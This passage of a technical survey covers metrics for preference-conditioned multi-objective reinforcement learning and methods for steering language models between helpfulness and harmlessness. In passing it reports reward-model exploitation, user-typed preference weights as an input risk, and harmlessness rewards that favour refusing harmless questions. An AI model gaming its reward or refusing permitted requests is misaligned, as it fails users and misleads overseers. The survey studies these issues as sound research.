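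Five episodes per setting are also too few for outcomes as random as collisions. Suppose two neighbouring settings average five and four collisions per shift, and collisions are independent. The difference between two five-shift averages then has a standard error of 1.3 collisions, which is larger than the true difference of one. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 takes 36 shifts at each setting.

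Zhu and colleagues computed their hypervolume scores from the median of the five episodes. The median is reasonable for running speed but not for accidents. If each episode has a one-in-five chance of a crash, the median number of crashes over five episodes is zero 94% of the time.

Hypervolume also depends on how the evaluation scores episodes that end early. Huang and colleagues gave their humanoids zero reward for every step after a fall, then repeated the calculation using only the steps before it. The policy with weighted rewards in ProtoMotions had a hypervolume of 0.316 under the first rule and 0.435 under the second, and was the best of the four methods under both. Scoring the remaining steps as zero penalizes a fall when all the rewards are positive, but with costs it makes failure look safe. A robot that tips over in the first minute has no collisions for the rest of the shift,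 so the evaluation has to assign a cost to the fall itself.

Results also vary between training runs, and choosing among them adds a bias. Felten, Gareev and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, recommend tuning the learning algorithm on one group of random seeds and computing the final scores on another. In their test, they tried 37 configurations on three seeds each and planned to evaluate the best one on ten new seeds. The best of 37 noisy scores is probably partly due to luck, and evaluating that configuration on new seeds removes the resulting bias.

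### Hypervolume

Suppose the robot works the ten-trip shifts from the second section. Each trip it drives results in one delivery and one collision, and its safety score is ten minus the number of collisions. If it parks after eight, five or two trips, its returns for deliveries and safety are (8, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 8), respectively.

Hypervolume is the size of the region between a reference point r and the set P of return vectors:

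HV(P, r) = volume of {z : r ≤ z ≤ v for some v in P}.

With two objectives, each vector and the reference point are opposite corners of a rectangle, and hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together. With the reference point at (0, 0), the area is 2 × 8 + 3 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 37. Removing the middle vector reduces it to 2 × 8 + 6 × 2 = 28, a loss of 24%.

A researcher who wants to allow for very poor delivery scores might choose (−10, 0) as the reference point. The area is then 117 with the middle vector and 108 without it. The loss is still nine units, but that is now only 8% of the total, so the missing policy looks much less important.

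The choice of reference point can change which set has the larger hypervolume. A policy that achieves only (6, 6) has a hypervolume of 36 with the reference point at (0, 0), just below that of the three vectors. With the reference point at (1, 1), the policy has 25 and the three vectors have 22. Felten and colleagues warn that one well-placed point can have a large hypervolume while a front of many points has a small one.

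Switching units, for example from collisions to collisions per thousand trips, multiplies every hypervolume by the same factor, as long as the reference point is converted too. Percentage differences therefore stay the same. They are still hard to interpret because they depend on the number of objectives. With five objectives and the origin as the reference point, improving every return by 10% raises hypervolume by 61%.

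Hayes and colleagues advise against relying on hypervolume because it doesn't measure anything a user values. A vector at the far end of the front can increase the hypervolume a lot even if nobody would choose it, and a useful vector close to its neighbours adds almost nothing to it.

### Sparsity

Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring returns. It sorts the values of each objective separately, squares the gaps and adds them up:

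SP(P) = 1/(|P| − 1) · Σ_j Σ_i (P_j(i) − P_j(i + 1))²,

where |P| is the number of vectors and P_j(i) is the i-th value in the sorted list for objective j. In the example, each objective has the values 2, 5 and 8, with two gaps of 3. The sum of squares is 36, and dividing by two gives 18. Without the middle vector, sparsity is 72. Lower values count as better, since a dense front gives the operator finer control.

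The easiest way to get a low sparsity is to do nearly the same thing at every setting. A policy that achieves (5.1, 4.9), (5, 5) and (4.9, 5.1) has a sparsity of 0.02. When Yuan and colleagues trained MODULI on amateur data for the walking robot, conditioning on the maximum returns of the whole dataset led to similar, mediocre behaviour across different preferences. Sparsity was 400, against 2,000 for their neighbourhood method, but hypervolume was also lower, at 4.02 million against 5.03 million. Zhu and colleagues therefore compare sparsity only between models that respond to the preference and have similar hypervolumes.

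Units matter more for sparsity than for hypervolume. If the robot carried ten items per delivery and the log recorded items instead of deliveries, sparsity would rise from 18 to 909, and nearly all of it would come from deliveries.

Stretching the whole front also raises sparsity. Doubling every return in the example would raise it from 18 to 72, even though the robot would perform better. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, divide each gap by the range that the front covers in that objective. The normalised sparsity is 0.5 both before and after the doubling. It is also 0.5 for the three nearly identical returns above, so it cannot show that a front is narrow. That is a drawback when evaluating their own method, which they say may cover only a narrow part of the front.

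### Expected utility

Expected utility asks how well the best available policy would serve an operator, averaged over the preferences that operators might have:

EU(P) = E_w [max over v in P of w · v].

With weights spread evenly between the two objectives, the three vectors have an expected utility of 6.5. Removing (5, 5) does not change this, because that vector lies on the line between the other two and its weighted sum never exceeds the higher of theirs. An operator with linear preferences therefore gains nothing from the middle policy, even though it contributes 24% of the hypervolume. But an operator who wants at least four deliveries and at most six collisions needs it.

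| Return vectors | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (−10, 0) | Sparsity | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2), (5, 5), (2, 8) | 37 | 117 | 18 | 6.5 |
| Without (5, 5) | 28 | 108 | 72 | 6.5 |
| Without (2, 8) | 31 | 81 | 18 | 5.75 |
| (5.1, 4.9), (5, 5), (4.9, 5.1) | 26 | 77 | 0.02 | 5.05 |

Losing the safest policy, as in the third row, leaves sparsity unchanged and lowers expected utility by 12%. But expected utility is an average that includes many operators who would never have used that policy. If the hospital's staff only enter safety weights between 0.8 and 1, expected utility falls by 32%, from 7.4 to 5. The distribution of preferences should therefore match the expected use, and a report should state which distribution it used.

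Hayes and colleagues also describe *maximal utility loss*, the worst shortfall any operator would suffer compared with the full front. If (2, 8) is missing, an operator who cares only about safety gets 5 instead of 8, a loss of 3. This measure suits safety problems better than an average does, but it requires the true front or a good substitute, such as the combined results of all the methods in a comparison.

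The metrics can change at different rates. Hayes and colleagues trained policies to avoid floods and meet demand when managing a water reservoir. In one training iteration, expected utility almost doubled while hypervolume rose by 30%.

### What disappears with the dominated results

Suppose engineers test the robot at 11 settings. Three give the returns above, and the other eight give (1, 1), which is one delivery and nine collisions. The eight poor results are dominated, so the procedure drops them and the hypervolume is still 37. But an operator who picked one of the 11 settings at random would get the poor behaviour with probability 8/11.

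A plot of all the results, with the dominated ones marked, shows this. Zhu and colleagues published such plots, and most of their methods' dominated results were on the hoppers and the walker. They allowed a tolerance of 3% to 8% before marking a result as dominated, because otherwise many results would be marked due to small random differences between runs.

Dropping dominated results also tends to keep those that scored well by luck. Suppose a policy ignores its setting and has a true return of (5, 5) everywhere, and each measured average has a standard error of 0.5. Among 501 settings, the highest delivery average will be about 6.5, and so will the highest safety average, usually at a different setting. The remaining results look like a trade-off curve, although the robot behaves the same way at every point. To avoid this, engineers can pick the undominated settings from one batch of episodes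 and measure their returns again on a new batch. Hayes and colleagues give similar advice for any policy about to be chosen from a front, since value estimates from training can also be wrong.

### Swapping the settings

The table compares three policies at the settings (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). The first responds correctly. The second is the same policy with its control reversed, so that asking the robot for safety makes it drive fast. The third achieves (5, 5) at every setting.

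| | Correct | Swapped | Always (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return at (0.8, 0.2) | (8, 2) | (2, 8) | (5, 5) |
| Return at (0.5, 0.5) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Return at (0.2, 0.8) | (2, 8) | (8, 2) | (5, 5) |
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 37 | 37 | 25 |
| Sparsity | 18 | 18 | Undefined |
| Expected utility | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | −1 | Undefined |
| Paired utility | 6.2 | 3.8 | 5 |
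| Mean cosine similarity | 1 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

Hypervolume, sparsity and expected utility are the same for the correct and swapped policies, because all three are calculated from the set of returns without the settings that produced them. Expected utility uses the best return vector in the set for each preference, but a conditioned policy given that preference may produce a worse one.

*Controllability* is the degree to which a change of setting changes behaviour in the intended direction. de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, propose measuring it with a rank correlation for each objective. The method ranks the tested settings by their weight on the objective, ranks them again by the return they achieved on it, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. Without ties, this is

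ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of settings and d is the difference between a setting's two ranks. The result is 1 if every increase in the weight raises the return and −1 if every increase lowers it. For the swapped policy, the differences are 2, 0 and −2, so ρ = 1 − 48/24 = −1.

Three settings can illustrate how a policy responds to its setting, but they are too few to test whether it follows the setting. If a policy ignored its setting and its returns varied at random, the three results would still fall in the right order one time in six. With five settings, the chance would be one in 120.

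The table's *paired utility* is the version of expected utility that Huang and colleagues used. It multiplies each preference by the return the policy achieved at that preference, then averages the results. Swapping the settings lowers this score, but the score reflects skill as well as obedience. A policy that always achieved (7, 7) would score 7, more than the policy that responds correctly.

### When ignoring the setting scores best

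De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested these metrics on three games, each with three objectives: Tetris, a version of Snake in which 256 snakes compete, and a simplified battle arena (MOBA) with two teams of five. They compared a conditioned agent with two agents that did not receive the preference as an input. One learned from a single combined reward, and the other trained under changing preferences, as the conditioned agent did.

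The researchers trained every agent with 30 seeds per game and reported the best runs. They then tested each conditioned agent at 30 weight vectors, with 128 episodes per vector in MOBA, four in Snake and 2,048 in Tetris. The last column of the table shows the conditioned agent's results.

| Game | Metric | Blind, one reward | Blind, changing preferences | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | Hypervolume | 1.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
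| MOBA | Expected utility | 2.31 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| MOBA | Cosine similarity | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Snake | Hypervolume | 1.17 | 0.31 | 1.02 |
| Snake | Expected utility | 1.99 | 1.76 | 1.97 |
| Snake | Cosine similarity | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Tetris | Hypervolume | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Tetris | Expected utility | 5.68 | 5.71 | 5.82 |
| Tetris | Cosine similarity | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

In MOBA and Snake, a blind agent had the highest hypervolume and expected utility. In every game, the conditioned agent scored worst on sparsity, where lower counts as better. Its sparsity was at least 12 times as high as the other agents' because only the conditioned agent produced a wide range of outcomes.

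The paper presents this as a failure of the metrics. They did fail to detect control, but the hypervolume in MOBA probably measured quality correctly. The researchers rescaled each objective to run from 0 to 1 across all the agents and put the reference point 0.1 below the worst values. The highest possible score was therefore about 1.1³, or 1.331. The blind agent scored 1.330, so it must have had nearly the best observed return on all three objectives at once. At almost any preference, an operator would have done better with that agent than with the one that had a setting. Evaluations should therefore compare a conditioned policy with the best single fixed policy as well as with other conditioned policies.

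Rank correlation showed where the conditioned agent responded:

| Game | Rank correlation between weight and return |
|---|---|
| MOBA | Gaining experience 0.74, avoiding death 0.52, destroying towers 0.06 |
| Snake | Avoiding death 0.96, eating food −0.16, eating corpses −0.66 |
| Tetris | Clearing several lines 0.87, dropping pieces fast 0.73, rotating pieces 0.70 |

The setting worked for every objective in Tetris. In Snake it controlled survival almost perfectly, but raising the weight on eating other snakes' corpses made the agent eat less of them (ρ = −0.655). The researchers suspect that the reward design caused this. The weights sum to one, so a higher weight on corpses leaves less for survival, and the snake may die too early to eat much. The pole-balancing policy's setting had the opposite of its intended effect for a similar reason.

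In Snake, the setting controls survival very well, but averaging the correlations over the three objectives gives 0.05, which would suggest that the setting has no effect.

All these agents learned online, over 150 million to three billion steps of play, so their scores do not show how often a setting fails after training on a fixed dataset, where gaps in the data might make failures more common. The metrics would be just as unable to detect swapped settings after such training, because they use the same returns however the policy learned.

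Researchers have also misread hypervolume as evidence of responsiveness in humanoid control. Huang and colleagues point out that a policy scoring 0.5 on each of five objectives at every preference would have a hypervolume of about 0.5⁵, or 0.03. Their policies' hypervolumes were at least three times as large, which they take as a sign of responsiveness. But a policy that ignored preferences and scored 0.8 on each objective would reach 0.33, more than any of theirs in that test. Their direct measurements of how the policies respond to preferences are much better evidence.

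### Other ways to compare a request with its result

*Cosine similarity* measures the angle between the preference vector and the return vector, and is 1 when they point in the same direction. It falls to 0.65 on average for the swapped policy in the example, which reflects the fault. But a policy that achieves (5, 5) whatever the preference still gets a fairly high 0.90. In the three games, the blind agents also scored between 0.65 and 0.79.

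Cosine similarity also does not show the direction of an error. If the operator asks for equal weights, the returns (8, 2) and (2, 8) both score 0.86, although one has eight collisions and the other has two. It also ignores the size of the returns, so (0.8, 0.2) and (8, 2) match the preference (0.8, 0.2) equally well. The score is highest when returns are proportional to the weights, which is the right target only if the setting specifies each objective's share of the total return rather than its weight in a weighted sum.

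Yuan and colleagues wanted to know how well MODULI served preferences that were missing from its training data. Their *return deviation* is

RD = average over missing preferences w of ‖G(w) − Ĝ(w)‖²,

where G(w) is the achieved return and Ĝ(w) is a network's prediction of the best return for that preference. On expert data for the two-objective hopper with gaps inside the preference range, MODULI and the imitation method MORvS(P) had nearly the same hypervolume, 20.7 and 20.6 million. Their deviations were 220 and 1,100. The two methods covered the front about equally well, but MORvS(P) was much further from what an operator would have wanted at the missing settings.

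This measure keeps each result attached to its setting, unlike the set-based metrics. Its weakness is still that the predicting network has to extrapolate. Squaring the distance also penalizes a policy that beats the prediction as much as one that falls short by the same amount. For safety, a signed difference would be more informative because it would show whether the policy had more or fewer collisions than predicted.

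When the setting is a budget, a plot shows obedience better than any single number. The horizontal axis shows the budget the operator entered, and the vertical axis shows the cost the policy incurred. Points on the diagonal mean the policy used exactly its budget, and points above it mean the policy exceeded its budget. Points far below the diagonal may mean that the robot gave up deliveries for no reason, so a second plot should show the reward at each budget. A flat row of points below the diagonal, like the one CDT produced for generous budgets, is harmless.

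Zhu and colleagues drew a similar plot of requested against achieved returns for MORvS(P), and the points followed the diagonal within the range of the dataset. However, they first combined the objectives into one weighted return, which can hide a missed safety target, so each cost needs its own plot. With equal weights, for example, a request for (5, 5) and a result of (8, 2) both come to 5, so the point would lie on the diagonal even though the robot had three more collisions than requested.

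Kim, Hong and colleagues plot costs alongside their fronts and mark each limit with a line. In navigation tasks with obstacles, two of the three competing methods exceeded a limit on at least one task. Hypervolume would not reveal these violations because it covers only the rewards, and ignoring a limit can make higher rewards easier to reach.

### What rank correlation misses

A perfect rank correlation is compatible with very different controls. The table gives the average number of collisions per shift for five imaginary robots.

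| Safety weight | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Rank correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 8 | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Barely responsive | 5.02 | 5.01 | 5 | 4.99 | 4.98 | 1 |
| One jump | 8 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 2.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two levels | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.87 |
| Wrong at the end | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

The second robot has a perfect score, but its setting isn't useful. Huang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their humanoids. When they weighted the rewards in ProtoMotions, raising the weight on foot clearance improved clearance in 88% of the pairs of settings they compared, and raising the weight on smoothness improved smoothness in 89%. From the lowest weight to the highest, however, foot clearance rose by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while smoothness rose by only 0.15. Weighting the advantages instead of the rewards halved the average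 response, but the average share of pairs in the right order fell only from 85% to 81%.

A slope, like the "own response" that Huang and colleagues reported, also shows the size of the response. They vary one weight from 0.05 to 0.95 in 15 even steps and keep the other weights in fixed proportions. Because the steps are equal, the intermediate values cancel and the average slope depends only on the two ends, so it is the same for the first and third robots in the table. Only the full curve shows that no setting of the third robot gives a collision count between about two and about eight. De las Heras Molins and colleagues found such flat stretches in some of their games, where returns stopped changing once the weight passed a certain value.

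The last robot is the most dangerous because it collides almost twice as often at the setting that should be safest as at the one before it, yet its correlation of 0.9 would pass most tests. Errors at this emergency setting deserve more attention than errors in the middle of the range.

Averages also don't show how much single episodes differ. In the earlier example, with independent collisions and settings that average five and four per shift, the safer setting has more collisions in about three out of ten pairs of shifts. This doesn't necessarily mean the policy is faulty, but a ward manager who judges the setting by one night's incidents will often conclude that it doesn't work. The rank correlation can also still be 1 if a setting lowers the average by preventing minor bumps while serious crashes become more frequent.

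Every metric covers only the settings that were tested. A grid of 30 vectors is fairly dense for two objectives but thin for five. Sweeps also hold the setting fixed for the whole episode, while the hospital would change it when visiting hours begin. De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested one such change in Tetris by moving all the weight to rotating pieces halfway through a game of 1,000 steps. The agent soon rotated pieces much more often, with a slight lag because the network has a memory of earlier steps. That lag is harmless in Tetris, but a robot moving at full speed when visitors enter may need to respond sooner.

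### A minimum report for a reward-safety policy

- The settings tested, the episodes at each, the number of training runs and how the researchers chose among them, together with the range of settings that the training data cover.
- A table with one row for every tested setting, including those with dominated results, that gives the average reward and the average of each cost separately.
- For each setting, the share of episodes over the budget, the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, and the number of serious accidents with an upper confidence limit on their rate.
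- Hypervolume with its reference point and scaling, next to the scores of the recorded behaviour and of the best single fixed policy. Expected utility should come with the distribution of preferences behind it.
- The rank correlation between the setting and each objective, the size of the change from one end of the range to the other, and the largest step in the wrong direction.
- A separate check of the safest setting. If another setting has a lower cost, the report should name it.
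- For budgets, a plot of requested against achieved cost that shows individual episodes.
- At least one test in which the setting changes towards safety in the middle of an episode, with the time until the behaviour follows.
- New episodes for every setting that engineers recommend on the strength of the sweep.

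## Trading helpfulness against harmlessness in language models

A chat model is also a policy. Its state is the conversation so far, its action is the response, and the operator can write the setting into the prompt. Suppose the hospital also runs a chat assistant, and someone asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. A nurse treating an overdose needs the number. On the public website, where the person asking may be in distress, it may be better to leave the number out and suggest a helpline. A single model could serve both nurses and the public if it followed the setting in its prompt.

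### What changes when the action is text

Most of these methods build on reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ for prompt x is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the score and σ is the sigmoid. The chat model then learns to earn high scores without moving far from its starting point. With two objectives, there is one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

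In most of this work an episode is a single response, so there is no remaining budget to track and errors have little chance to build up over time. Trial and error is also less risky than for a robot, because a chat model can write a dangerous response that only the reward models score and nobody reads. Many methods therefore generate new responses during training and use the fixed dataset of human judgements only to train the reward models.

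Those learned scores are less reliable than a count of collisions. The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so neither a harmlessness score of zero nor a gap of one has a particular meaning. Each research team rescales the scores in its own way, so a weight of 0.5 represents different trade-offs in different papers. The chat model may also learn to write responses that the reward model overrates, much as an offline actor exploits its critic's errors.

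The preference input is also more exposed in a chat model. Visitors cannot reach the input that carries the robot's preference vector, but a chat model reads its preference weights as text, in the same stream as the user's message. It therefore has to distinguish the operator's weights from any that a user types.

### Requesting scores in the prompt

The simplest method is return conditioning applied to text. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) scores every response in a dataset with each reward model, writes the scores into the prompt and trains the model to reproduce the response. Few responses in the dataset score well on every reward, so it then prompts the trained model for high scores, discards responses that fall below a threshold on every objective, and trains on the rest.

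In use, software turns the operator's weights into requested scores. With two objectives, it requests the highest score in the dataset for any objective whose weight w is at least 0.5. For a smaller weight, it requests a score 2w of the way from the lowest to the highest. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2, the software requests the highest helpfulness score and a harmlessness score 40% of the way up. With equal weights, it requests the maximum of both. PEDA avoids such requests because hardly any record matches them, a gap that the second round of training partly fills here. Yang and colleagues needed about 10% of the computing time of reinforcement learning with a separate run for each weighting.

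Two other methods often serve as baselines. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) trains a separate language model for each weight vector, directly from preference data. Rewarded Soups trains one model per objective and averages the models' parameters, weighted by the preference.

### MO-ODPO: ranking the model's own responses

In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) put the preference weights in the prompt. Their method, MO-ODPO, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

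```
repeat:
    draw a prompt x and weights w, rounded to one decimal place
    x' = "Helpfulness: w1, Harmlessness: w2", followed by x
    draw two responses from the model, given x'
    score each response y: s = w . rewards(x, y)
    winner = the response with the higher s
    make the winner more likely, relative to the loser, given x'
```

The last step reduces the loss

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺ | x′) / π₀(y⁺ | x′)) − log(π(y⁻ | x′) / π₀(y⁻ | x′))]),

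where y⁺ is the winner, y⁻ the loser and π₀ the model before training. The smaller β is, the further the model can move from π₀ before the loss flattens out.

The table shows two possible responses to the painkiller question, with invented scores.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score at (0.8, 0.2) | At (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the number | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
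| Points to a helpline | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The same pair trains the model to give the number under the first weights and withhold it under the second. As with TORA's labels, training uses only which response ranks higher, not by how much.

Gupta and colleagues used a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, for both the chat model and the reward models. They trained on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and on a dataset of Reddit summaries. Across 11 weightings, MO-ODPO's front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and a model that had the same weights in its prompt but learned by ordinary reinforcement learning. It did not dominate the front of a version of Rewarded Soups whose specialists also trained with online DPO. That version reached the highest score on each single objective but produced worse compromises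 between objectives.

A model can learn to exploit the reward models used to train it, so a larger model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, also compared 1,000 responses. A method won if its response was better on one objective and at least tied on the other. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3% to 15% higher than the baselines'.

The results depended on how often each weighting appeared in training. On Anthropic-HH, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On the summaries, drawing mostly balanced weights produced a model that behaved nearly the same at every weighting. Gupta and colleagues avoided both failures by tuning the distribution for each dataset, and they caution that weights in the prompt guide the outcome but do not guarantee it.

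### Multi-Objective Control: matching scores to weights

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, train for obedience directly. Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), also writes the weights w into the prompt, but it maximises

c₁ w · J − c₂ max(0, MSE(R̄, w) − φ).

J contains the usual training objective for each reward, and R̄ is the vector of average scores at this setting. MSE is the mean squared difference between the scores and the weights, and φ = 0.1 is a tolerance. At each step, the algorithm chooses c₁ and c₂ so that the update improves both terms if possible. It estimates them from quantities that PPO already computes, so training takes about as much compute as it would for a single objective. One graphics card was enough for a model with seven billion parameters.

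The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with small reward models based on GPT-2. They measured control with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of settings whose results are in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Method | Harmless and helpful: hypervolume | Tau | Humorous and helpful: hypervolume | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 10.22 | 1.00 | 14.18 | 1.00 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 9.26 | 0.91 | 6.69 | 0.78 |
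| Separate models for five weightings | 9.05 | 1.00 | 6.77 | 1.00 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.91 | 0.96 | 6.10 | 1.00 |

MOC doubled the hypervolume for humour but raised it by only 10% for harmlessness. A high tau is also easier to achieve than it seems, because the ranking uses the angle of the score vector. Tau could be 1 even if harmlessness fell as its weight rose, as long as helpfulness fell faster. In a test with three objectives, He and colleagues ranked each score separately. MOC's tau was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and 0.51 for helpfulness, compared with 0.23, 0.43 and 0.34 for Rewards-in-Context.

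MOC also did well on weights it wasn't trained on, with a tau of 1 in all four groups tested. However, the training weights covered the whole range in steps of 0.1, so every test weight was within 0.05 of a training weight.

When the harmlessness weight is zero, a plain weighted sum would ignore harmlessness, but MOC's penalty lowers it, which is worrying for safety. This happens because MOC rescales the scores so that an average response gets 1, while the weights sum to 1. The harmlessness target at this setting is therefore zero, which is two standard deviations below average. If helpfulness stays at its target, the penalty keeps lowering harmlessness until it is about 1.1 standard deviations below average.

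The penalty does improve control. When He and colleagues removed it from a version based on Qwen2.5-7B, tau fell from 0.96 to 0.56 and hypervolume from 10.9 to 6.3. A penalty that applied only to scores below their targets might keep some of this benefit without training the model to be harmful, but the ablation did not include one.

### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Other methods learn only from recorded data, without generating new responses. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) object to weights because few users could explain what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" implies. Their algorithm, MOPO, trains a policy to maximise how often people would prefer its responses on one objective, while keeping the rates for the other objectives above set minimums. It applies these minimums to deliberately low estimates of the rates, since errors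 from a finite dataset could otherwise hide a violation.

In practice, MOPO derives the minimums from what an earlier version of the model achieved. The published algorithm has no preference input, so a different trade-off requires another training run. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, MOPO did better than Rewards-in-Context on helpfulness (0.39 against 0.18) and humour (0.22 against 0.07), but slightly worse on harmlessness (0.17 against 0.20).

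Bhatnagar, Groth and Madani (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning via Smooth Tchebysheff Scalarization*, extend DPO with smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, which can reach compromises that a weighted sum misses. They standardise each reward by its observed distribution, so that units matter less. Their method had the highest hypervolume in eight of nine settings. They tested it on language models that design proteins, so it is still unclear whether it would help a chat model.

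### Written rules in place of weights

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) uses a written description of allowed content as the setting, instead of a weight. The operator writes this *safety config*, and the model receives it before the conversation. A game studio can, for example, allow blood and dead bodies in its stories but not severed limbs, a distinction that a weight cannot express.

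Their training method, CoSAlign, starts from eight categories of risk, such as violence and privacy violations. Each category can be allowed or forbidden, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and ten templates turn these into 2,560 written configs. The method pairs each training prompt with four configs, some that allow what the prompt asks for and some that don't. It then collects varied responses from GPT-4o and from a copy of it fine-tuned to refuse less.

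Automated judges give each response an error score. A forbidden risk adds a large error, failing to address the prompt a medium one, and an allowed risk a small one. A refusal therefore gets a lower error score than a forbidden answer but a higher one than an allowed answer. Because even an allowed risk adds some error, the scoring doesn't reward the model for adding violence just because the config permits it. Training uses 122,000 pairs of responses with different error scores.

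The evaluation scores each response's helpfulness from 0 to 1, then multiplies it by +1 if the response follows the config and by −1 if it does not. A refusal counts as zero. The CoSA-Score is the average over all responses. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the percentage of responses that were helpful and safe, followed by the percentage that were helpful and unsafe. "Unseen" configs involve weapons, drugs or sexual content, which the researchers left out of training.

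| Method | Seen configs: safe, unsafe | Score | Unseen configs: safe, unsafe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Config and five examples in the prompt | 28.6%, 1.8% | 0.217 | 20.2%, 3.0% | 0.141 |
| CoSAlign | 52.0%, 5.2% | 0.408 | 42.8%, 8.0% | 0.293 |
| CoSAlign, then the model checks its own response | 45.5%, 3.0% | 0.368 | 36.6%, 4.0% | 0.274 |

CoSAlign nearly doubled the score, but it also made unsafe responses almost three times as common. In the score, a helpful, safe response offsets an equally helpful, unsafe one. On unseen configs, CoSAlign gained about 4.5 safe responses for each additional unsafe one, or about 16 with the self-check. An operator who considers one unsafe response as bad as ten lost safe responses would therefore do better with the self-check, although it lowers the score.

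Zhang and colleagues also wrote five realistic configs with 40 prompts each and had people judge the responses. CoSAlign was helpful and safe on 77% of the prompts, and helpful but unsafe on 8%. It was least reliable on requests that the config only partly allowed.

Later work leaves open whether preferences are better set with text or numbers. He and colleagues argue that numbers give finer control and that words are easier to understand. They suggest, but have not built, a small module that would translate an instruction into weights. Such a module could handle "be more careful", but it would lose the distinction between blood and severed limbs.

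### Showing examples instead

A third form of setting is a handful of past decisions. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) introduces ICRM, a reward model that takes examples, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, before it compares two new responses. The hospital could show it which responses its staff had approved, without naming a weight or writing a rule.

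ICRM predicts the probability that the first response is better and how certain that probability is. During training, a penalty discourages confidence based on few examples. With N examples and a penalty of strength λ, the ideal prediction for a training pair is

(1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ).

With λ = 0.1, that is 92% after one example and 99% after eight.

Hong and colleagues mixed examples of harmless requests the model should respond to with examples of dangerous requests it should refuse. As the share of "should respond" examples rose, ICRM became more accurate on harmless requests and less accurate on dangerous ones. On a separate set of moral dilemmas, they reversed the preference in some of the examples and measured the share of ICRM's judgements that followed the reversed preference. With 64 examples, this share differed from the share of reversed examples by only eight percentage points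 on average, so the examples control the size of the change as well as its direction.

ICRM also follows examples that favour harmful or dishonest responses, matching their preference up to 89% of the time. It only scores responses, so engineers would still have to train a chat model with its scores or use them to choose among several drafts. Hong and colleagues trained a model with ICRM's scores only for mathematics.

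### How real is the conflict?

All these curves rest on the assumption that making a model more harmless makes it less helpful. Suppose 100 people write to the hospital's assistant, and 20 of them want help with something dangerous. A model that answers everyone gives 20 dangerous answers. One that refuses only those 20 gives 80 useful answers and no dangerous ones. One that refuses everyone is no safer, and the other 80 people get no help.

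Only the step from the first model to the second is a real trade-off. But if the harmlessness metric gives cautious answers a higher score even on harmless questions, the step from the second to the third looks like a trade-off too. An average over all prompts does not distinguish the real trade-off from the apparent one.

The reward models probably add to the conflict in this way. Gupta and colleagues deliberately chose conflicting rewards, and they note that preference data for different objectives usually come from separate datasets. A helpfulness model that has seen few dangerous requests may reward detailed help with fraud, and a harmlessness model trained mainly on hostile conversations may reward refusals everywhere.

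Some of the published responses fit this explanation. He and colleagues asked their model which superpower it would not want. With all the weight on harmlessness, it said it would not want to run fast, and with equal weights it replied with a question. Neither response prevents any harm, so any difference in their harmlessness scores comes from the reward model.

ICRM provides a more direct test, because Hong and colleagues trained it on the same data with two different base models. The version based on Llama-3.2-3B showed a clear trade-off between responding and refusing. The version based on Qwen3-4B could be highly accurate on both at once, and with 32 examples it reached a hypervolume of 0.99 out of 1. Much of the trade-off in the Llama version was therefore due to the limits of that judge.

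On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels the more helpful response and the safer response in each pair, the Qwen version reached a hypervolume of only 0.40. This is not necessarily a failure, because no judgement can satisfy both labels when they disagree. On a test made up only of such pairs, five evenly spaced compromises between the two labels would have a hypervolume of 0.375.

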